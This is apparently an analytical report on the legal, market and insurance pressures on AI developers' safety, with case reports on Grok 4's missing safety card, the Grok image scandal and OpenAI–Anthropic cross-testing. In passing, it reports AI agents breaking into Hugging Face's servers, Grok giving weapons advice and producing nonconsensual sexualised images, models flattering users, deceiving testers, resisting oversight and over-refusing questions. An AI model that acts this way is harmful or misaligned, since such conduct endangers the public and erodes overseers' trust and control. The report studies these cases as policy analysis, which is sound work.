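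Unlike a private plaintiff, Bonta can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he or anyone else lost money, and he can ask a judge to stop a public nuisance, meaning a danger to many people, before it injures anybody. Such an order is the nearest thing in current law to a court requiring a developer to act on a safety warning, although a judge would want much stronger evidence than the warning itself.

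The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a large developer. But courts sometimes count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

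### From a broken promise to a deceptive statement

California's complaint covers OpenAI's public statements as well as its conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. No statute required OpenAI to make these assurances. If he wins, a voluntary commitment will have become enforceable because the company advertised it and did not keep it.

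The eight states that sued on 14 October use much the same approach. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. The states' main complaint is harm to users, but they also cite AI cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

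One of their demands goes well beyond consumer protection. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may well doubt that misleading claims about a chatbot justify control over a company's research. But a developer under such an order could not simply pay and carry on, as it could with a fine.

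Consumer protection suits can also become expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued just after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. In the invented example near the start, the developer gained $300 million from an early release. If it had a 5% chance of paying as much as Meta, its expected cost would be $900 million, three times that gain. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI, and that litigation took years.

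The Federal Trade Commission can bring similar cases across the country under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. Under the policy the agency has followed since 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers.

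Suppose a developer tells customers that it never releases a model with a serious flaw that outside testers have found. A rival then reports such a flaw, and the developer releases the model unchanged while repeating the promise. The FTC could argue that the promise misled customers who chose the model partly because they thought it was safe. The rival's report would help show that the developer knew its claim was false, though the agency would have to confirm the flaw was real.

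This power has large gaps. The developer can avoid it by making no promise, by saying only that it takes safety seriously, or by openly withdrawing its promise before the release. A law against deception therefore puts the most pressure on companies that make specific commitments, which may discourage others from making them.

The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. Instead, the FTC normally obtains an order that requires the company to keep its promises, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order like this could make a voluntary safety commitment binding, but seven years passed between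 Facebook's order and its penalty, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Warnings from a competitor as proof of knowledge

In the cases described here, the plaintiffs say the defendants learned of the danger from their own research, tests and employees. As reported, none of these cases relies mainly on a public warning from a competing AI developer.

A banking case, *Lesti v. Wells Fargo* (2013), comes closer. People who said they were victims of a fraud accused Wells Fargo of knowing about it. They alleged that another bank, SunTrust, had sent Wells Fargo a request under a federal program that lets banks share suspicions of money laundering, and that Wells Fargo had also received a warning letter and investigated the accounts itself. Conway cited the case as an example of facts that can support an inference of actual knowledge.

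So at least one court has considered a competitor's message as part of the evidence that a company knew of wrongdoing. But the message was private, concerned fraud, and was only one of several facts. The judge was deciding whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether a jury could hear the evidence or would believe it. Conway distinguished such facts from mere "red flags", which do not prove knowledge. A developer accused of helping someone else do wrong might argue that it honestly disbelieved a rival's warning, so the warning was only a red flag. That argument would help less in an ordinary negligence case, where the question is what a careful company would have done.

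There is no comparable AI case yet, but that is weak evidence of how judges would treat one. Rivals have rarely tested each other's unreleased models, so they have had few findings to publish. A plaintiff could use a warning only if someone later suffered the harm it described, and many cases settle before a judge decides what evidence to admit. The lack of precedent does affect developers now, because their lawyers have to guess how much an ignored warning would add to the damages, and an executive who wants to release a model can choose a low guess.

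### Changes to the law

California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to companies that developed, modified or used the system. They can still argue that someone else was partly to blame. The law does not create a new right to sue, so victims still need a claim such as negligence.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make advanced AI models, and for those who use them, when someone misuses the systems (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. If prosecutors had to prove that executives knew of the danger, a rival's public warning would become valuable evidence. Otherwise, the developer would have a reason to look for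 dangers whether or not anyone warned it.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would have treated AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would have settled nationally whether AI systems are products, a question Conway answered only in part for Florida.

Other proposals would make suing harder. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let independent bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Legislators later amended the bill, so the final text may not give them the same protection.

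The effect of such protection on cross-testing depends heavily on its form. If certification were a complete defence, the hospital would lose its case even if a rival had warned the developer about the exact attack that followed. If certification only created a presumption that the developer had been careful, the hospital could use the warning to rebut it. Legislators could also make protection lapse when a credible new danger emerged, which would give developers a strong reason to investigate their rivals' reports.

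The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would have protected developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their models at work. In return, developers would have had to publish technical information about how the models worked and where they failed. The protection would not have covered recklessness, so a patient might still have been able to sue a developer that consciously ignored a rival's warning.

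Congressional Republicans also proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Goldman thought the moratorium might have limited lawsuits like Garcia's, depending on its final wording. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

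## Market data: whether customers, investors and insurers punish unsafe products

A developer can lose customers, investors and insurance cover even if it never loses in court. Economists have measured such losses in other industries for decades, mostly by tracking how a company's share price moves when bad news comes out. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it should fall as soon as they think customers will leave, months before the accounts show any lost sales.

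### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, and an event study tries to separate the effect of one piece of news from the rest. The researcher first estimates how the company's shares normally move with the market. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis that sets out the usual steps, does this with 120 trading days of prices and stops about ten trading days before the announcement in case the news leaks early. The predicted return on any later day is

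*R* = *α* + *βM*,

where *M* is the market's return that day, *β* is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and *α* is their average return when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this prediction.

Suppose a rival publishes a warning on a day when the market falls 2%. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.5, the developer's shares should fall 3%. If they fall 6% instead, the abnormal loss is 3%, or $15 billion for a company worth $500 billion. If investors expect the developer to pay $5 billion in legal and repair costs, the other $10 billion is the reputational loss.

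The $5 billion is usually the least certain number. Nobody can observe what investors expected the company to pay, so researchers often use what it eventually paid or assume a figure. If investors had expected it to pay $12 billion, the reputational loss would be only $3 billion.

Random price movements also make a warning's effect hard to measure. If a developer's shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, an abnormal fall of 3% or more will happen on roughly one day in fifteen without any special news. Researchers therefore average over many similar events, and they can say much less about a single warning. In the invented example near the start, another $140 million of reputational loss was enough to make the developer wait. That is less than 0.03% of the value of a $500 billion company, far too little for an event study to detect. So a warning could change a developer's decision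 without visibly moving its share price.

### Car recalls

A car recall resembles what Musk has in mind, because the public learns of a safety defect and the manufacturer has to fix it. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) was the first well-known event study of recalls. Stephan reports that it examined 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981 and found an average abnormal loss of 2.48% over the eleven trading days around the announcement. In major recalls, shareholders lost nearly seven times the direct cost, according to *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988). Competitors' shares also fell.

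Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Many were so close together that the original study could have attributed a fall in share price to the wrong recall. They corrected the data and dropped overlapping recalls, which left 29. The average abnormal loss shrank to 0.31%, which could easily have been chance. Only one recall had a significant effect on the manufacturer's shares, and competitors' shares did not react.

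The smaller sample also makes a real effect harder to detect. If each share moves 2% a day independently of the market, the average eleven-day return across 29 recalls has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for 63 recalls. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust the original estimate, but it does not prove that recalls cost shareholders nothing beyond repairs.

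Marcus and Bromiley tried to replicate the original result with somewhat different data and methods. They found a similar fall in the two days around a recall, but it had almost disappeared after ten days. Most of the fall came from Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s. Investors may have worried less about Chrysler's reputation than about whether the company could survive another large bill. They would not have that worry about a developer with plenty of cash.

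Stephan's own sample of 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles, shows an average effect very close to zero. But he left out Chrysler, where Marcus and Bromiley found most of the reaction. Some studies of recalls more generally do find an effect. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 recalls announced by US agencies between 1990 and 2014 and found significant abnormal losses at the announcement, as well as a brief rise in competitors' shares.

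A warning's effect on competitors matters to a company deciding whether to issue one. If investors think only one developer's model has a flaw, they may expect that developer's customers to move to the company that found it. If they think every leading model has the flaw, the warning could also hurt the company that issues it, which would give rivals with similar training methods another reason to keep quiet.

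Even a reliable average loss would deter executives only if they knew about it. Marcus and Bromiley cite a Ford financial officer who recalled that the company's shares fell on the day it was acquitted over the Pinto's fuel tank and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. They also cite a study of alleged corporate crimes in which share prices did better than predicted in over 40% of cases, although the average effect was negative. An executive who remembers one or two examples could easily conclude that investors don't care.

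### Accounting fraud

The evidence for reputational losses is much stronger when companies deceive their investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities took action against between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. The companies' abnormal losses averaged 38% of their market value over the whole series of announcements in each case, from the first sign of trouble to the final penalties.

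They attribute about a quarter of this loss to investors learning the true state of the accounts. That part is not a penalty, because a company that had invented profits was never worth its old share price. They attribute 8.8% to expected fines and lawsuits, and the remaining two thirds to lost reputation. A company worth $1 billion that suffered the average loss would fall in value by $380 million, of which about $93 million would be the correction, $33 million the expected legal penalties and $253 million the lost reputation.

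This reputational loss represents the sales the company is expected to lose and the higher prices it is expected to pay for credit and supplies. It was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. It also tended to be larger at companies that depend on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers and suppliers take on trust because they cannot easily write them down or enforce them. AI developers make many such promises. A business that lets an AI agent read its email and pay its bills cannot check in advance everything the agent might do, so evidence that the developer lied about safety could cost the developer a lot of money.

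The study covers only companies that the authorities caught, but a developer will multiply the penalty by the chance of exposure. Cross-testing could help by raising that chance. If exposure would cost a developer $10 billion and rivals' tests made it 30% likely instead of 10%, the expected cost would rise from $1 billion to $3 billion without any change in the law.

But a federal enforcement action is much more credible than a competitor's accusation. Investors know that the agency has investigated and does not sell a competing product. Accounting fraud also harms investors themselves, so it isn't surprising that they react strongly to it.

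### Pollution

Pollution is a better test of the theory because most of its victims neither buy from the company nor own its shares. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in polluters' share prices with the penalties they paid. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each.

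Investors reacted to the news, with shares losing an average of 1.69% when the first report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges. But the legal consequences can explain these losses. In cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, much more than the average share-price loss of 0.62%.

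A company's share price can fall by less than the company has to pay if investors had already expected some of the costs, or if a settlement was smaller than they feared. When the researchers leave out cases that first became public at settlement, they attribute 20.5% of the share-price loss to reputation, but this figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies that went on to pay larger fines lost more value. The type of harm made no clear difference to the loss.

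Mirova points out that the sample ends before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, either of which might have made investors less forgiving. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and repeated the study with newer violations. Share prices fell less after the newer violations, and the reputational loss was again insignificant, so there was no sign that investors had begun to impose reputational penalties on polluters.

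### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The usual explanation for the difference between fraud and pollution is that customers and investors protect themselves. An investor whose company has falsified its accounts has reason to expect worse treatment, and so does a customer whom a company has cheated. Someone who buys paint from a factory that has poisoned a river may disapprove, but gets the same paint and has no such reason.

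Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides one for British finance. It uses 341 press statements about enforcement, issued from 2001 to early 2011 by the London Stock Exchange and the Financial Services Authority, then the main UK financial regulator. Neither body normally announced an investigation until it had finished investigating and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and its legal cost at the same time, so the researchers did not have to guess what penalty the market expected.

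Companies lost nearly nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines when their misconduct harmed customers or investors. But share prices did not react when the misconduct harmed third parties, for example by letting criminals launder money. The reputational loss did not depend on the size of the fine, and larger companies lost proportionately less.

If AI customers behave the same way, Zuckerberg is right that a developer would lose business over an agent that deletes its users' files. But the developer might lose very few customers, apart from hospitals, over a warning that its model helps criminals attack hospitals. Investors would still care about that danger if they expected courts to make the developer pay damages. But then they would be reacting to legal liability, and reputation would add little further pressure.

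Harm to strangers can also hurt customers, however. A company that uses an AI agent may be sued if the agent breaks into someone else's network, and may worry that the agent will attack the company's own systems next. A warning that explains those risks would probably have more commercial effect than one that mentions only the danger to the public. None of these studies covers anything like a global catastrophe, which would harm customers and strangers alike, so they provide little evidence of how investors would respond if they believed a warning about one.

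### Why AI incidents are hard to measure

Nobody appears to have published a comparable event study of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. The usual method does not work for OpenAI or Anthropic because neither had publicly traded shares when the incidents occurred. Investors in private companies agree on a price every few months at most, and by then much else has changed. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have daily share prices, but investors value them largely for their advertising businesses, so news about one model would have to be very bad to have a noticeable effect on those prices.

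Investors may sell a company's shares after an AI error for reasons other than safety. Reuters reported that Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value on 8 February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained an error about a space telescope. The error injured no one, and Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably more worried that Google was falling behind than that its chatbot was unsafe. If so, the fall would have encouraged Google to move faster.

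### OpenAI's revenue after the Hugging Face attack

The available figures show strong growth in OpenAI's revenue. Its finance chief said annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). On 13 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's role in the attack became public, The Business Times reported a revenue run rate of more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September, Axios reported annual recurring revenue of almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

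These figures come from press reports, not audited accounts. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the number. If both later figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue grew by about three quarters in less than seven weeks, which seems very fast even for OpenAI. But they may measure different things. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while recurring revenue counts only subscriptions and similar continuing payments, and companies define both terms differently. The August figure may also reflect sales made before anyone knew about the attack.

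If the figures are even roughly right, customers did not leave in large numbers. But OpenAI's rapid sales growth does not show what its revenue would have been if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face. The attack cost OpenAI $5 billion a year in revenue if sales would otherwise have reached $75 billion, and nothing if they would have reached $70 billion anyway.

OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, on 3 September, so the September figure may include new sales that offset losses elsewhere. Comparing OpenAI with a similar developer that had no incident would help, but Anthropic and Google had disclosed intrusions of their own. Altman's count of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users doesn't show whether anyone left because of the attack, since he announced it in October 2025, nine months before the attack.

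If customers ignored the attack, they behaved much as the pollution studies predict. The agents broke into another company's servers, but ChatGPT kept working, so a person who used it to write letters had little reason to expect worse letters.

### The share-price falls of 14 September

AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, citing CNBC, reports that SoftBank closed 10% lower in Japan, while SK Hynix fell more than 6% and Samsung Electronics more than 4% in South Korea. These figures are not adjusted for the wider market's movement that day.

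The falls in SoftBank, SK Hynix and Samsung shares fit a fear of slower growth across the AI industry, which is also how La Tercera explains them. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its share price is among the few public signs of what investors think OpenAI is worth. A fall in SoftBank alone might have suggested that investors were punishing OpenAI for unsafe models. But SK Hynix and Samsung make memory chips, which every large developer needs. If customers left OpenAI for a safer competitor, the chipmakers would lose little, because that competitor would need more chips. They would lose a lot if all the developers slowed down together.

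This reaction is unhelpful for Musk's plan because investors who sell when they expect a delay increase *B*, the value of releasing now in the earlier inequality. If postponing a model would reduce a developer's market value by $2 billion, the losses it faces for ignoring a warning must be $2 billion larger before postponement makes financial sense. Investors might react differently if one developer delayed because of a specific flaw, particularly if they thought the delay would prevent a lawsuit, but the September falls provide no evidence about that.

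### Stock-market listings

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons, while Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are would depend partly on "market pressures" and partly on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

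Huamani and Chan reported that by mid-September, OpenAI had said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. This is the clearest sign that safety problems affected a developer's plans to raise money, but OpenAI's reasons are uncertain. It may have feared that investors would pay less after the attack, or it may have wanted to finish that work without public shareholders pressing it to release models. It also had an incentive to present any delay as responsible.

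A company that lists in the United States has to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and people who buy its shares can sue if the prospectus is seriously misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a rival warned about a developer's best-selling model a month before the developer listed, the developer's lawyers would have to decide whether investors needed to know. The developer might therefore carefully investigate a warning it would otherwise ignore. The timing also gives an unscrupulous rival more power, since a false alarm could delay the developer's access to billions of dollars.

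Once listed, the developer would have to keep its risk disclosures up to date. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. They mentioned damage to reputation most often. But most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and an investor can learn almost nothing about a particular model from a sentence saying that AI systems may make harmful mistakes.

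Listing would also give each developer a daily share price, so economists could measure how investors react to a warning, and executives who own shares would immediately see the reaction to each warning or delay. If investors responded as they did on 14 September, a listed developer might feel more pressure to release its models than a private one.

### Corporate buyers and employees

Businesses are better placed than individual users to act on a technical warning. They can ask their own specialists to check it, and a large customer can demand changes before it renews a contract. Businesses have already restricted AI tools to protect themselves. In 2023, Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers uploaded confidential source code.

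Developers have addressed customers' worries about legal risk when sales depended on it. Many businesses feared that an AI system would copy protected text or code and leave them to face the lawsuit. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims and to pay any damages. Two months later OpenAI offered similar protection to its business customers. No statute required either promise, but customers would otherwise have had to pay for these claims themselves, which gave the developers a commercial reason to cover them.

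A buyer could ask for the same protection against harm caused by its agents. It could also require the developer to tell it about any rival's warning and let it cancel the contract if the flaw remained. The developer would then pay for part of the harm to strangers. But a buyer that has built its software around one model may find switching expensive, and will hesitate to do it over a danger mainly to other people. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". One difference is that an airline crash endangers the airline's own customers.

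Skilled employees may be harder to replace than customers. Freedman told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused. Several senior safety or ethics staff had recently left the company, though their departures alone do not show why they left. If Freedman is right, a credible warning could hurt a developer by driving away its own staff, who understand the evidence and can easily find work with a competitor. This pressure would weaken if the researchers who cared most about safety had already left.

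### Insurers

An insurer has a financial reason to find out whether a model is dangerous, because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a business would pay $200,000 a year to insure agents built on one model, but $500,000 for agents built on a model that a rival developer has credibly criticised. It would save $300,000 a year by switching to the first model. If 10,000 businesses faced the same choice, they would together save $3 billion a year by leaving the riskier developer, so they would have a reason to leave even if none of them cared about harm to strangers.

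Insurers have mostly responded to AI more crudely, by seeking the option to exclude it from coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

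An exclusion puts some pressure on developers, because a business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself will want a safer agent or a promise that the developer will pay. But an exclusion for all AI applies equally to every model, so a business that chooses carefully gets no more cover than one that chooses badly. When nobody sells cover for AI, a rival's warning cannot affect premiums. Insurers also no longer need to learn which models are dangerous, so businesses lose a source of expert advice.

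Some insurers do examine individual AI systems. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. It is designed for errors and declining performance, so it suits a chatbot that starts giving customers wrong answers much better than a model that criminals use to attack a hospital.

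The developers' own insurance also seems small compared with the harm they might cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the $10 billion in harm from the hospital attacks in the earlier example. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. A flaw in a widely used model could lead to that many claims, so insurers have the most reason to refuse cover for the kind of danger that cross-testing is supposed to find.

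## Case reports: public safety disputes between AI developers

AI developers and their employees have publicly criticised other developers' safety practices several times since 2025, and the criticised companies sometimes made changes afterwards. It is hard to tell whether the criticism caused these changes, because the companies were usually also under pressure to make them from journalists, regulators or staff, or after an embarrassing failure.

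### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and gave subscribers access straight after the livestream, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* (2025). It did not publish a system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, its dangers and the tests it went through. Most leading developers publish one with each major model, although Google and OpenAI had both released some models before their cards were ready.

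Two researchers at rival companies objected within about ten days. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that he could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. He also thought Grok's "companion mode" worsened emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests.

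Both men were employees posting on X as individuals, so their criticism was not a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic. Barak wrote that he "didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor", but said competition was not his reason for posting. If a researcher with a Harvard position to return to felt he had to explain himself, others may well have kept quiet.

Anyone could check that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, but the suggestion that it had done no testing was less well supported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. The company did not answer her questions about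 whether a system card existed.

xAI did eventually publish one. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It contained results that the public would have wanted in July. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and described filters that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that the model answered at most 1% of a large set of plainly criminal requests, even when testers used tricks to get round its restrictions.

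*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, gives reasons to doubt that last figure. According to the post, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it launched. About a week after the card appeared, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later refused. The card originally named the UK's AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok's hacking ability. A day or two later, xAI removed the name but kept the conclusion, and did not change the card's date.

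The rival researchers' influence on the card is hard to judge. xAI had published a draft risk policy six months earlier and promised a new version within three months, so that version was already overdue. European Union rules for general-purpose AI models had started to apply on 2 August, and the card mentions customers in the EU, but models already on sale had until August 2027 to comply. xAI was also recovering from a scandal in which an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler" days before the Grok 4 launch. The researchers' posts got the missing report into the news, which probably helped, but the six-week gap was long enough that these other pressures could also have played a part.

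xAI reacted much faster to the scandal itself. It apologised, and when Grok 4 showed similar behaviour it changed the model's instructions within about a week and published the changes. Anybody on X could see a chatbot praising Hitler, whereas few people notice that a technical document is missing.

Publishing test results did not make xAI act on them. Its risk framework, released at about the same time as the card, required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, before xAI could release it. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the framework made no such exception. It also argued that passing would not have been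 reassuring either, because MASK reveals almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

xAI's disclosure did improve. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 17 November, the day that model launched, and describes tests done before release. By then a new law was also approaching. California had passed a statute in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, starting in January 2026. The framework that xAI (2025) issued on 30 December cites the statute and claims to comply with it. From then on, rivals' criticism and xAI's legal duties pointed the same way.

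Publishing a report takes little effort, so fairly weak pressure can be enough to make a developer do it. Withholding Grok 4 for six weeks would have been a much greater burden for xAI, and the company did not do it. Barak and Marks spoke after the release, when it was too late to ask for a delay.

### The Grok image scandal

Grok caused a much bigger dispute a few months later, and this time governments led the criticism. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok generated these images on a huge scale and posted them publicly.

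On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced his own on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. California still sent xAI a formal demand to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Reuters journalists who tested Grok in early February could still obtain some sexualised images of people who had not consented.

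X restricted a popular feature about two weeks after the abuse began to spread rapidly, and tightened the restriction within days of the first national bans. Rival developers had little visible part in this, and they have no power comparable to that of regulators and governments. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and a country that blocks a service immediately cuts the company off from its customers there.

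The two Grok disputes are an imperfect comparison of rivals with governments because the complaints differed. The images had identifiable victims who could complain, and many countries already had laws against such images. The July 2025 complaint was about missing paperwork and possible future harm. A government would probably have acted more slowly on that complaint than on the images, and a rival with a specific, alarming test result might have had more effect than Barak and Marks did.

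### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

On 27 August 2025, a week after xAI published its card, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on their company blog that they had spent part of the summer testing the other's models. OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies tested only publicly available models, hoping to find problems their own tests had missed.

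OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether tricks could defeat their restrictions, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed against their users. Anthropic used simulated conversations and tasks to test whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or undermined human oversight. Each company switched off some of its own models' external safeguards for the tests, so the results don't show exactly how the models would have behaved for ordinary customers.

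In the best-known result, from OpenAI's test for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more mistakes. Whether that favours Anthropic depends on whether the reader cares more about avoiding wrong answers or getting right ones. In a hypothetical example, one model refuses 70% of questions and gets half of the rest wrong, while another refuses 10% and gets 40% of the rest wrong. The first model answers 15% of all questions wrongly and 15% correctly, while the second answers 36% wrongly and 54% correctly. A company that wanted to embarrass its competitor could truthfully report either the wrong answers or the right ones.

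Anthropic's most serious finding was that, in its simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. It judged that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them when it should have disagreed. Mint adds that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule.

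Neither company said the other's models were unsafe to release. All six were already on sale, and Anthropic presented its findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as a research comparison, without asking OpenAI to withdraw either model. This matters for Musk's plan because help with biological weapons is the first danger he wants rivals to test for. The published reports are consistent with two explanations for Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic may have thought the simulations were too artificial to justify a stronger response. It may also have wanted OpenAI to describe Claude's faults in the same measured tone.

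OpenAI did not announce any model changes in response to Anthropic's tests. It said that GPT-5, which it had released three weeks earlier, did better on sycophancy, made-up facts and resistance to misuse. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but so many users complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Customer pressure had thus brought back one of the models that Anthropic found too willing to help with harmful requests.

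The reports could matter in later lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over GPT-4o the day before Anthropic published its findings on 27 August 2025. He had died four months earlier, so the report could not have given OpenAI notice of any danger to him. A plaintiff whose relative died after the report came out could cite a competitor's written finding that GPT-4o tended to agree with users too readily. But the finding was general, and OpenAI would answer that nearly every model had the same fault.

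Access also depended on goodwill. Around the beginning of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but nothing in law required it to let the exercise continue.

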